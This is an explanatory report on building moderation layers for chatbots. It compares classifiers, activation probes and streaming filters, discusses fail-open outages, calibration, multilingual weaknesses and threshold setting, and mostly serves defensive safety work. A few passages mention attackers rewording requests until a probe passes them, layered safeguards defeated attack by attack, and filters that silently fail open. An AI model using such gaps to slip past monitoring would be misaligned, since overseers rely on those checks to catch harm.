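OpenAI's classifier, omni-moderation, is free. It takes text or images and returns an overall flag, plus a yes-or-no label and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, such as harassment, illicit advice and instructions for self-harm. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (June 2026) still describes the September 2024 version, so the classifier is old compared with the models it screens.

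Deployers can instead run Llama Guard, a line of classifiers from Meta, on their own computers. Llama Guard 4, which appears to be the newest, has 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and takes text and images, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*. Llama Guard returns "safe", or "unsafe" with the codes of the violated categories. *Llama Guard*, documentation from Mozilla.ai, lists 14 categories, from violent crimes to abuse of a tool that runs code.

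The retailer's problem may not fit any provider's categories. If the assistant recommended mixing bleach with limescale remover, it would break rule C2, but none of OpenAI's 13 categories covers advice that could hurt someone by accident. Microsoft's definitions of self-harm list descriptions of accidental self-harm and first-aid tips as "safe", which is sensible for first aid but suggests that the careless recommendation could pass too.

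Specialist language causes a related problem, because a general classifier may not recognise a harmful request phrased in technical terms. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the request is for help in misleading people. Choi and colleagues collected 2,646 technical terms from finance, medicine and law and used them to build training data for a specialised classifier. Some of their labels are debatable. For example, they class a question about arbitrage betting (covering every outcome at different bookmakers to lock in a profit) as harmful, though they concede the practice isn't always illegal. A bank and a betting site could reasonably disagree about that question, and a fixed classifier can't suit both.

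Models that take the deployer's policy as input avoid this limitation. One is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025 for anyone to download, in two sizes of about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. OpenAI does not appear to have released a successor. The deployer supplies a policy and a piece of text, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before it returns a label. If the deployer asks, it also returns a rule number and a short reason. The retailer could rewrite C2 and test the new version on old conversations within hours.

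OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. In some of OpenAI's recent launches, safety reasoning by its internal version of the model used up to 16% of all computation. Putting many rules in one prompt also reduces accuracy slightly, so the retailer would do better to send only those that could apply.

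To save money, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers that pick out conversations on sensitive subjects, and has the reasoning model review only those. The reasoning model therefore never reviews anything the first stage misses. If the retailer used a fixed-category classifier for the first stage, careless advice about cleaning products might never be checked against rule C2. A word list, though crude, would work better here. Any conversation that mentions bleach, limescale remover or a few dozen other products could go to the reasoning model, and a false match would use only a little computing time.

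A probe is a small classifier that estimates whether text is harmful from a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes the text. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) ran labelled texts through Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They then trained a probe to predict each text's label from the 4,096 activations in the model's last layer at the final token. The probe had 12.6 million parameters, less than 0.2% of the main model's size, and ran in under a millisecond. The paper cites delays of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for separate guard models.

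Estimates of the saving vary enormously. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) cites roughly a million times less computation than a separate language model would need, while Khatri and colleagues mention a system whose probes matched external classifiers at a fortieth of the cost. The comparisons involve different systems, but even the smaller saving would make it practical to check every token. The Iris Cyber Probe, described in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), does this, scoring both users' requests and the model's behaviour for signs of hacking.

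Khatri and colleagues argue that an outside attacker can't easily defeat a probe without access to the model's internals, but they did not test this. One of their three datasets includes requests that disguise their purpose, but they used only its plain requests, and they list resistance to attack as future work. An attacker who knows nothing about the model's activations can also try different wordings until one gets through.

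A retailer that rents its model can't normally use probes, because the provider doesn't give customers the activations. A company that hosts an open model can, but it will probably need to retrain its probes whenever it changes models. It also has to track which activations belong to which conversation, because software that serves many users at once combines their requests in each computation. *Undercurrent* (2026) tries to solve this problem.

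Deployers can combine several checkers so that one catches what another misses, but this works only if the checkers have different weaknesses. Two classifiers with the same categories would probably both pass the careless recommendation about bleach. Bengio and colleagues also cite research in which attackers defeated several layers of safeguards by designing an attack for each layer.

### Checking text as it appears

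Most chat applications stream their replies, displaying the text while the model is still writing it. Streaming makes the wait feel shorter but complicates the reply check. A check at the end has the full context but, as *PGuard* (2026) stresses, cannot undo what the user has already read. OpenAI's moderation scores for generated replies have this limitation because they arrive only after the model has finished.

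Checking each token as it arrives is faster but less reliable. If the retailer's assistant begins, "Mixing these two products will", the sentence could end in a warning or a recommendation. According to *FreoStream* (2026), checkers that work without the rest of the reply tend to block harmless text on sensitive subjects and miss some harmful replies to disguised requests.

*SentGuard* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the system holds back each sentence until a checker approves it, while the main model continues writing. This would handle the example above, but not a reply that spreads a dangerous procedure over several harmless-looking sentences, unless the checker checks each sentence together with the earlier ones. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes StreamGuard, a checker trained to forecast whether a partial reply is likely to turn harmful. It caught more harmful replies in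 time than a comparable checker that looks for the point where the harm begins. However, a system that acts on forecasts may cut off a reply that would never have turned harmful.

Cloud companies offer a simpler choice. *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, from Amazon's cloud service AWS, describes two modes. In the default mode, the service holds back each chunk of text until the filter has checked it. In the other, the user sees each chunk immediately while the filter runs in the background and blocks later chunks if it finds a problem. For its agents, AWS checks every 50 characters by default, according to *StreamingConfigurations*, and larger chunks mean fewer checks but a jerkier display.

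Microsoft has a similar background mode, in which the warning can arrive up to about 1,000 characters after the offending text, according to Microsoft's *Content streaming*. That is roughly 170 English words, longer than many customer-service replies, so the retailer's customer could read the entire answer before the filter flagged it. The application would then have to delete text from her screen. The retailer's replies are short, so it would do better to hold each one until the check is complete. The customer would wait a little longer but would never see advice that the retailer has to retract.

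### When the checker fails

When a checker crashes, responds too slowly or returns something the application can't interpret, the system must either let the text through unchecked (failing open) or block it (failing closed).

According to Microsoft, its filter fails open, meaning that if the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request still completes without filtering and the service returns the ordinary code for success. The only sign is an error message in the part of the response that normally holds the filter's results. A deployer that doesn't look for this message won't know that the reply went unchecked. A dashboard that counts flagged replies would also show fewer violations during an outage, which staff could mistake for an improvement. The log should therefore record "not checked" separately from "checked and safe", and staff should get an alert if the share of unchecked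 replies rises.

OpenAI also returns an error instead of the scores when its moderation step fails. Its sample code then stops, but the deployer can choose to continue. *Undercurrent* offers the same choice for probes that can interrupt a reply. It also offers a time limit and a "circuit breaker", a standard device that stops calling a component after repeated failures.

Neither failing closed nor failing open suits every question. If the retailer's assistant fails closed on everything, a broken checker will block even questions about deliveries, and if it fails open on everything, harmful messages could get through while the checker is down. The retailer could use its word list to decide, since a list that runs on its own servers will probably keep working during an outage elsewhere. Delivery questions would go through unchecked, while questions about bleach would get a fixed message telling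 customers never to combine cleaning products. The pharmacy from the earlier example would need a fixed message with a crisis line, because an error screen is a bad reply to someone who has just said he wants to die.

### Who supplies which part

| Part | Model provider or cloud company | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Content policy | General rules on acceptable use | Rules for its own products and users |
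| Main model | Training to decline harmful requests | Standing instructions |
| Prompt and reply checks | General classifiers with default settings | Choice of settings, and checks for harms the defaults leave out |
| Retrieved documents | Optional attack detectors | Choice and marking of documents |
| Actions | Block or annotate | Messages, rewriting, helplines and human review |
| Failures | An error message | Detecting it and deciding what to do |
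| Records | Monitoring for abuse of the provider's own terms | Logs of its own checks and decisions |

Microsoft's filter grades hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high. By default, it blocks medium and high in both prompts and replies, according to Microsoft, but deployers can change this. Microsoft's documentation describes the "low" setting as the least restrictive and "high" as the most restrictive. These descriptions look reversed, because "low" flags everything from low severity upwards and "high" flags only the most severe content. A deployer that trusted them and chose "high" for safety would get the weakest filter short of turning it off. Microsoft trained and tested these text classifiers in only eight languages, so a retailer with Polish or Turkish customers has to test them itself.

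A deployer can also lose moderation settings when turning a chatbot into an agent that uses tools, for instance to place orders. If the agent has its own settings, they replace those of the underlying model, according to Microsoft. In the company's example, a deployer sets up violence checks for the agent's prompts and final replies but not for its tool calls, so nothing scans the calls or their results.

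A provider can supply good general classifiers because violent and hateful content looks similar across applications. But it can't know that a particular shop sells both bleach and limescale remover, which are dangerous to mix. Nor can it know that a customer has just threatened a neighbour if the threat came in an earlier message and the shop's code sends only the last one for checking.

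## How reliable are moderation classifiers?

One moderation classifier may miss half of the harmful texts that another catches, yet raise fewer false alarms, so no single number describes how reliable a classifier is. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared 13 models on about 1,400 texts, about 200 from each of seven public datasets. Roughly half of the texts from each dataset were harmful. The texts include requests to chatbots (some disguised), chatbot replies, remarks about minority groups, and harmless questions that sound dangerous. Each text kept the label from its original dataset, and each model decided whether to flag it.

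Six of the models are general-purpose language models that Hu instructed to act as moderators, four are dedicated moderation classifiers, and the other three are for reference. The table covers six of the seven datasets. It omits the one about whether everyday actions are immoral, because the dedicated classifiers aren't meant to judge that.

| | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Six general models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% |
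| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% |

If the pharmacy ran Llama Guard 3 on 100 harmful and 100 acceptable texts like these, it would wrongly flag about 5 acceptable texts and miss about 35 harmful ones. WildGuard would wrongly flag about 13 and miss 11. The pharmacy should probably prefer WildGuard, because a false alarm may only show a customer a crisis line they don't need, while a miss could lead to a death. A writing tool for crime novelists might reasonably choose Llama Guard 3, since its users would abandon a product that kept blocking their murder scenes. With either classifier, many alerts could be wrong, because most live messages are acceptable.

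Many of ShieldGemma's misses occur because its policy covers only four types of harm, but they still matter to a deployer who needs it to catch every type. WildGuard's and Aegis's scores are probably slightly inflated, because each model's training data overlaps with one of the test datasets.

The average for the general models is misleading. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of acceptable texts across all seven datasets, and OLMo 2 7B missed 54% of harmful ones. Without Llama 3.1 8B, the average false alarm rate in the table would be about 23%. All six models are also small, open, and old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-5.4 mini, a newer OpenAI model that Hu included for reference, had a false alarm rate of 9.7% and a miss rate of 19.4% on the full set, comparable to the rates of the dedicated classifiers.

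A general model's results can also depend on small details of its instructions. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 97% of the harmless questions that sound dangerous, but only 49% after Hu reworded the instructions. OLMo 2 at first missed 80% of the immoral actions in the seventh dataset. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", it missed only 2% but wrongly flagged 73% of the acceptable actions. A deployer that uses a general model as a moderator should retest it whenever anyone edits the prompt.

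### Calibration

Calibration is how well a classifier's scores match the real probability of a violation. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 texts that score 0.9 are violations.

To measure calibration, Hu grouped each model's decisions by confidence, then compared each group's average confidence with the share of its decisions that were right. All six general models were overconfident, with average gaps of 13 to 37 percentage points. The dedicated classifiers did better, with an average gap of about 13 points on datasets that did not overlap with their training data.

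A correction called temperature scaling reduces overconfidence. It converts each probability *p* into log-odds, ln(*p*/(1−*p*)), divides the log-odds by a constant, and converts the result back into a probability. For one of the general models, Gemma 2 9B, the best constant was about 6.2. A confidence of 99% has log-odds of about 4.6. Dividing by 6.2 gives 0.74, which is a confidence of about 68%. Across the six models, the correction made the gap roughly three to six times smaller.

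The correction never moves a score across 0.5 or changes the order of the scores, so it doesn't change the verdicts. A well-calibrated model can still moderate poorly, as OLMo 2 did when it missed more than half of the harmful texts despite having one of the two smallest calibration gaps. A correction fitted to Hu's data won't transfer to live traffic, because half of the test texts were harmful, and where violations are rarer, the same score corresponds to a lower probability of a violation. A deployer therefore has to fit the constant on a labelled sample of its own traffic.

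Confidence can still help deployers decide which texts people should review. When Hu set aside the half of Gemma 2's decisions with the lowest confidence, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.3% to 8.4%. For OLMo 2, which was more often confidently wrong, it fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%. Few deployers could afford to have people check half of all decisions, so the practical gain would usually be smaller.

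### Specialised fields and unfamiliar data

Choi and colleagues, who built the classifier for finance, medicine and law, also assembled a test of 2,275 prompts and replies from those fields. They report F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision (*P*) with the share of harmful items caught (*R*). The formula is 2*PR*/(*P*+*R*), so a classifier gets a high F1 only if both *P* and *R* are high.

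Some classifiers did far worse on the specialised prompts than on six public datasets. OpenAI's score fell from an average of 36.7 to 0.5, and ShieldGemma's from 68.4 to 17.3. Differing rules explain part of this, since the test counts unqualified professional advice as harmful and OpenAI's classifier has no category for it. Llama Guard 3 fell from 78.9 to 71.1, while WildGuard stayed at about 84. WildGuard's overall score for replies also barely changed, but it scored only 62.8 on medical replies, against more than 82 in finance and law. A hospital relying on the overall score would miss this weakness.

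The specialised classifier scored 93.3 on prompts and 92.7 on replies. It had an advantage because Choi and colleagues generated its training data and the test by similar methods. Without the specialised training data, its score on prompts fell to 85.3, about the same as WildGuard's. Experts checked only the test's finance labels, and these experts were co-authors with banking experience. The medical and legal labels rest on agreement among three language models.

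Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) show the effect of training data more clearly in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*. They trained three classifiers from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, each on a different dataset, and tested each on all three datasets. Each pair of figures in the table gives the false alarm rate, then the miss rate.

| Training data | Tested on AEGIS2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
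|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AEGIS2.0 | 13.5% / 14.0% | 12.3% / 15.5% | 3.0% / 22.1% |
| WildGuardMix | 38.5% / 7.8% | 6.2% / 13.7% | 5.2% / 12.2% |
| ToxicChat | 12.6% / 26.1% | 6.7% / 36.3% | 2.3% / 9.7% |

The classifier trained on WildGuardMix raised six times as many false alarms on AEGIS2.0 as on its own dataset. Its F1 fell only from about 89 to 82, so anyone looking at F1 alone would see a modest decline. The same classifier wrongly flagged just 4.8% of the acceptable prompts in a test built around harmless questions that sound dangerous, so a classifier that does well on one test of over-flagging may do badly on another. The classifier trained on ToxicChat had the opposite problem, missing nearly four times as much on WildGuardMix as on its own data.

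Some of these errors probably arise because datasets use different definitions of harmful content. Hu had two language models relabel 25 texts from an earlier Aegis dataset and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The two models' labels agreed more closely with each other (0.91) than with the dataset's labels (0.68 and 0.61). The sample is tiny, but a deployer's definition of harmful content will also differ from that of any public dataset. A vendor's published error rates are therefore a poor guide until the deployer has tested the classifier on examples labelled under its own policy.

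### Naming the rule

A classifier can detect that a text breaks a rule without identifying which one. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems*, measured this gap on 1,500 items derived from a working moderation system, 934 risky and 566 harmless. The system sorts risks into 16 broad categories, which branch into 64 narrower ones and then 94 narrower still.

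Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was given only the list of categories in its prompt. It recognised 95.7% of the risky items as risky and wrongly flagged 6.4% of the harmless ones, but it gave the exact category for only 46.7% of all items. Most of its correct answers were for harmless items, which have just one possible label. The published figures imply that it gave the exact category for about 18% of the risky items. It did so for 7.5% of the 237 items that belonged in the narrowest categories.

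This matters because the rule often determines the action. If the household goods retailer's checker classified a customer's mention of suicide under C2, the rule on cleaning products, the customer might get a refusal instead of a referral to a crisis line. Wrong categories would also distort the retailer's counts of each kind of violation, even if the total were correct.

Sun and Zhang turned about 300,000 labelled examples of past decisions into more than 105,000 short notes, which typically describe a situation, a common mistake and the right decision. For each new item, the system added the ten most relevant notes to the prompt. This raised the share of exact answers from 46.7% to 82.1% overall, and from 7.5% to 76.4% in the narrowest categories. It also raised the false alarm rate from 6.4% to 7.1%, which meant flagging about four more harmless items, and doubled the average response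 time to 0.58 seconds.

Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model, still needed the notes. It gave the exact category for 67.6% of items without them and 90.4% with them, presumably because they contain the company's own conventions, which can't be guessed. Few deployers have 300,000 labelled examples, but a small company could write a short summary of past lessons from its own logs. Using one such summary for every item raised Qwen3-8B's score to 69.4% and cut its false alarms to 5.2%.

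These results may somewhat overstate how well language models perform, because a language model suggested the first labels and people then reviewed them. The mix of items also differs from live traffic, so the overall percentages are better for comparing methods than for predicting daily performance.

### Other languages

Most of the tests above are in English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open systems in eleven languages. It used hateful statements without slurs, swearing or explicit insults, and harmless sentences that look hateful, such as one that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. The table shows false alarm and miss rates for the three most recent systems.

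| | English | Eight other languages, range | Arabic | Hindi in Latin script |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41% / 15% | 40–50% / 19–42% | 43% / 50% | 23% / 72% |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26% / 9% | 23–31% / 9–24% | 29% / 63% | 20% / 77% |
| PolyGuard | 61% / 1% | 59–65% / 1–6% | 69% / 16% | 57% / 40% |

The larger Qwen3Guard made fewer errors of both kinds than the small one in English, but missed more harmful content in Arabic and Hindi. PolyGuard's developers list both languages among the seventeen they trained it for, so a deployer should not take a vendor's list of supported languages as evidence of protection. All three systems had their lowest false alarm rates in Hindi, so a company that tracked only complaints about wrongful blocking could conclude that its Hindi speakers were the best served.

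The false alarm rates are much higher than a deployer would see on ordinary messages, because the harmless sentences were chosen to look hateful. The developers built these systems to judge requests to chatbots, which is a different task from detecting hate speech. Two of the researchers founded a company that sells a rival approach to detecting harm, and the third advises it, but they released the output for every test case so others can check the numbers.

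A classifier that misses most harm in a language can still have excellent precision. *SingGuard* (2026), a paper about another classifier, reports that 95% of the prompts Llama Guard 3 flagged in one multilingual set of toxic prompts were harmful, but that it caught only 29% of the harmful prompts in that set and 58% in a second set. Staff who reviewed only the flagged prompts would find few mistakes, because they would not see the harmful prompts the classifier missed.

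Arabic and Hindi have far more training data than most languages. Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, tested 15 models in ten African languages with less. They began with questions from African doctors, teachers, lawyers and other experts, and used language models to write a policy for each question and conversations that obeyed or broke it. Google Translate then produced the African-language versions. These are the F1 scores of some of the models:

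| | All in English | African-language conversation, English policy | All in an African language |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion parameters | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion parameters | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |

A retailer using gpt-oss-safeguard for Swahili-speaking customers would apparently get better results by leaving its policy in English. This is not true of every model, so the retailer should test the policy in both English and Swahili. Results also varied between African languages. When everything was translated, the models Abdullahi and colleagues compared misclassified 24% of cases in Swahili and 44% in Nyanja, a language of Malawi.

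Translation errors may account for some of the gap. One native speaker checked 20 samples in each of only four languages, and Abdullahi and colleagues relied on automatic quality scores for the other languages. Still, nearly all the models did worse outside English, often by a wide margin. Some classifiers also flag certain dialects of a language more than others.

### When people disagree about the right answer

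French was an exception in the test by Sabadin and colleagues. The three newer systems separated hateful from harmless French sentences at least about as well as individual native speakers did. But those speakers had called 55% of the officially harmless sentences hateful. Whether the systems moderate French well depends on whether the official labels are right, and many of the speakers would dispute those labels.

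Experts disagree too. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts to improve replies to people in distress. Experts who rated the replies agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, according to the Kenyan newspaper The Star (2025). This is less impressive than it sounds, because two people who each approved half of the replies at random would agree 50% of the time.

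*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement between labellers, which call for different remedies. The retailer could run into all three. One labeller might judge the customer's angry question when the task was to judge the assistant's reply, and better training would fix that. Two others might disagree about whether "I could murder my neighbour" is a threat because rule C2 doesn't define one, so the retailer should clarify the rule. Others might understand the rule and still disagree about how much an adult should be free to learn about dangerous mixtures. More training or clearer wording won't settle that, so someone at the company has to decide whose view the policy should follow.

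Many organisations settle disagreements between labellers by majority vote, which produces the same label whether the dissenter was careless, had noticed a gap in the policy, or held a minority view. Hiring more labellers would average out carelessness, but not differences in values. *PluriHarms* (2026) found systematic disagreement among people who rated how harmful prompts were.

Test designers often leave out contested cases. Hu excluded statements about minority groups that people had rated 3 on a five-point toxicity scale, and Choi and colleagues discarded texts unless at least two of their three language models chose the same category. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but it probably makes classifiers look better than they would on a deployer's borderline cases. Ruiz (2026), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, tested two families of models on social media content. The larger models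 tended to do best where people agreed, but often did worse than medium-sized ones where people disagreed. Fixed tests can also understate how much a user who is trying to evade a classifier will get past it.

A deployer can find its contested cases by having at least two people label the same sample independently, and it should publish their agreement rate alongside the classifier's error rates. If the pharmacy's staff disagree about one in five borderline replies, a 5% miss rate on those replies means little until someone decides what the policy requires.

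## Where should the threshold be set when violations are rare?

Suppose a company's homework helper sends a million replies a day, and 0.1% of them violate its content policy. That makes 1,000 violations and 999,000 acceptable replies. The company screens every reply with Llama Guard 3, which has the 34.5% miss rate and 4.8% false alarm rate that Hu measured. The classifier catches 655 violations and wrongly flags about 48,000 acceptable replies, such as an explanation of how gunpowder changed warfare. Its precision, the share of flagged replies that are violations, is about 1.3%. On a test set where half of the texts are harmful, the same error rates give a precision of 93%.

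WildGuard, with a miss rate of 10.9% and a false alarm rate of 13.1%, would catch 891 violations and wrongly flag about 131,000 replies, so only 0.7% of the replies it flagged would be violations. Compared with Llama Guard 3, it would raise about 350 more false alarms for each extra violation it caught.

If π is the prevalence, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then precision is

π(1 − *m*) / (π(1 − *m*) + (1 − π)*f*).

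When violations are rare, the false alarm rate has to fall roughly in proportion to prevalence to keep precision the same. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks. With a false alarm rate of 1%, its precision is 47.6% if 1% of interactions are attacks. If only 0.1% are attacks, it needs a false alarm rate of 0.1% for about the same precision. Deployers rarely know the prevalence exactly, so the paper recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible prevalences.

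### False alarms on ordinary traffic

The homework helper may do better than this, because benchmarks often include harmless texts chosen to look harmful, while most of its traffic is about fractions and French verbs. *PGuard* reports that WildGuard flagged 0.35% of the replies in one collection of ordinary, supposedly harmless exchanges and 1.43% in another. At those rates, the homework helper would get about 3,500 or 14,300 false alarms a day. If WildGuard still caught 891 violations, its precision would be about 20% or 6%.

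Benchmarks can also understate false alarms. In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) ran several classifiers on 3,000 random prompts that Polish users had sent to chatbots. Llama Guard 3 had a false alarm rate of 9.3%, nearly twice the rate in Hu's mostly English test. Annotators judged the flagged prompts by the classifier's own policy and found that only 13.6% violated it.

The company can estimate its classifier's false alarm rate without labelling anything, by measuring the share of all replies that the classifier flags. If only 0.1% of replies are violations, that share can exceed the false alarm rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. The estimate becomes unreliable when the false alarm rate is close to the violation rate.

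### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

Suppose a reply has probability *p* of violating the policy. If the moderation layer acts on it, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a false alarm. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *p* × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when *p* × C_miss is greater than (1 − *p*) × C_false, which rearranges to

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

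If a miss is 50 times as costly as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/51, or about 2%.

When violations are rare, acting on every flag can be worse than having no classifier, even if a miss counts for much more than a false alarm. If a company has 1,000 violations a day and counts a false alarm as a loss of one unit and a miss as a loss of 50, it loses 50,000 units a day with no classifier. Acting on every flag from Llama Guard 3 would bring the loss to about 65,000 at the benchmark error rates, so the company would do better to switch it off or, preferably, raise the threshold. With WildGuard, the company would lose 136,000 at the benchmark rates but only about 20,000 with a false alarm rate of 1.43%. Hu did a similar calculation for six general models. When at most 5% of content was harmful, OLMo 2 had the lowest loss, even though it misses more than half of harmful texts. Giving misses more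 weight favoured models that miss less.

The rule works only if scores are calibrated on live traffic. Suppose the company's scores are well calibrated on a test set where half of the texts are violations, but only 1 in 1,000 of the homework helper's replies is a violation. If violations and acceptable replies otherwise look the same in both places, a score of 0.5 corresponds to only a 0.1% probability of a violation on live traffic. A reply would need a score of about 0.95 to reach the 2% cut-off. If the company set the threshold at 0.02, it would act on replies whose probability of being a violation is as low as about 0.002%.

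Different harms need different cut-offs because the consequences of false alarms and misses vary. When the homework helper detects a possible mention of self-harm, it might keep its reply and add a helpline number. A false alarm would then briefly puzzle the student, while a miss could lead to a death. If the company considers the miss 500 times as bad, the cut-off is about 0.2%. For mild profanity, the helper might block the reply, and a student who loses a useful answer is arguably worse off than one who reads a rude word. If the false alarm is twice as bad as the miss, the cut-off is 67%. A reply with a 5% chance of each problem should therefore be shown with the helpline number added. Wróbel and colleagues likewise intend self-harm flags to lead to support instead of blocking.

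Any threshold implies a judgement about how much worse it is to miss a suicidal message than to raise a false alarm, even though nobody can measure this exactly. With calibrated scores, the common default of 0.5 treats the two errors as equally bad. Vendors' category thresholds may not reflect the relative harm of these errors at all. One version of *PGuard*, for example, flags a reply as unauthorised legal advice at a score of 10%, but as harmful to mental health only at 99%. Its developers chose these thresholds on a labelled validation set, and the scores need not be real probabilities, but a deployer should still check what the thresholds miss before adopting them.

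Changing the threshold for a single category can substantially reduce false alarms, but the classifier may also catch fewer toxic prompts. Wróbel and colleagues found that their classifier flagged too much content about crime, and corrected the threshold for that category. On real prompts, the smaller version's false alarm rate fell from 1.2% to 0.63%, and its precision rose from 67% to 78%. On a set of toxic prompts almost entirely about crime, the share it caught fell from 70% to 56%.

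### A cheap check before a careful one

In a two-stage system like OpenAI's, the first check uses little compute and its flags only trigger a second check by a more thorough model, so many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage.

Suppose the homework helper runs WildGuard first, at its benchmark rates, and then a careful model with an invented miss rate of 5% and false alarm rate of 2%. WildGuard passes about 132,000 replies to the careful model, including 891 violations. The careful model catches 846 of these and wrongly flags about 2,600 acceptable replies, so precision rises to 24%. On its own, the careful model would have caught 950 violations, but it would have wrongly flagged about 20,000 replies and had to process all one million.

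This calculation multiplies the two false alarm rates, which is correct only if the checks err independently. They may not, because both could easily wrongly flag a murder scene in a student's short story. In the worst case, WildGuard would also flag every acceptable reply that the careful model wrongly flags, and all 20,000 false alarms would remain.

Real checks seem to share many errors. On one set of ordinary exchanges, *PGuard* used alone flagged 0.215% of replies, and a second classifier used alone flagged 0.144%. If their errors were independent, both would wrongly flag about 0.0003% of replies. The combination actually flagged 0.056%, about 180 times as many. That was only 16 replies, some of which may have been real violations, but we would expect fewer than one if the errors were independent. The second check was still useful because it removed about three-quarters of the first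 one's flags.

When a lightweight first check decides what a more careful model reviews, violations that the first check misses never reach the careful model, and there can be many of them. *WebOverlay* (2026), a paper on detecting pop-ups and similar overlays on web pages, reports that a lightweight first check had to discard about a third of the real overlays to halve the careful model's work. The paper recommends running the careful model on everything, except when traffic is too heavy.

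The saving depends on how much traffic reaches the second check. According to *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of screening for web attacks, a second check that examines 5% of traffic costs more in total than the first once each examination costs more than 20 times as much as one by the first check. At 1% of traffic, the figure is 100 times. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe an Anthropic system that screens for help with weapons of mass destruction. The system sent about 10% of traffic to a second classifier roughly three times as expensive as the first, so the first accounted for about 77% of the cost. A later version, with a probe as its first stage, flagged only 0.05% of live traffic. At that rate, it would flag 500 of the homework helper's replies a day.

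Google's design in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses two thresholds on a probe's score. The probe decides the clear cases at either end, and a language model examines those in between. Moving the thresholds closer together saves money but leaves more borderline cases to the probe.

### Guaranteeing a false alarm rate

A threshold that gives 1% false alarms on a test sample may give more on live traffic, even if the traffic hasn't changed, because the sample was small or unrepresentative by chance. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that accounts for this sampling error.

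The company finalizes its classifier, then collects *n* replies that people have confirmed as acceptable and scores them. For each new reply, it counts how many of the *n* scores are at least as high as the new one, adds 1, and divides by *n* + 1. It flags the reply if the result is at or below the target false alarm rate. With 999 acceptable replies and a target of 1%, the company flags a new reply only if it scores above the tenth-highest of the 999.

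The guarantee holds because a new acceptable reply from the same source as the other 999 is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of landing in the top ten is 1%. Tied scores can only make the rule stricter. A lower target requires a larger sample, because with *n* confirmed acceptable replies, a new one has a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of ranking first. For a target of 0.01%, or about 100 false alarms a day, the company needs at least 9,999 confirmed acceptable replies.

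*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on emails, with a target of 1%, and compared it with the usual practice of choosing a threshold on a validation set. The table lists the false alarm rate, then the miss rate.

| | Usual threshold | Conformal threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| BERT, a small model trained for the task | 0.8% / 0.4% | 0.6% / 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% / 6.2% | 0.8% / 12.5% |
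| GPT-4o | 1.5% / 11.3% | 0.1% / 43.6% |

In the headline result, the conformal threshold would reduce BERT's false alarms from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails if 2% of emails were malicious. This result is for phishing and spam, not chatbot replies. BERT's usual threshold already met the 1% target for false alarms, so the reduction came from a slightly stricter cut-off that the company could have chosen without conformal prediction. Claude's results support the method better, because its usual threshold produced four times as many false alarms as intended.

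The guarantee does not cover GPT-4o's miss rate. The model gave only ten different scores, so the cut-off could move only in large steps. Bista and colleagues would not deploy it at this setting. Averaging three runs produced finer scores and a miss rate of 26.8%, at three times the cost.

The guarantee fails when new acceptable replies differ from those in the sample. When Bista and colleagues set BERT's threshold on legitimate emails from one collection and tested it on another, the false alarm rate was 2.1%, twice the target. The homework helper could have the same problem if the company collected its sample in September and exams changed the questions in May. If the company samples only replies that its old filter let through, the scores will be biased low, and the new threshold will be too low as well. Any update to the classifier requires new scores and a new threshold, preferably from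 a fresh sample.

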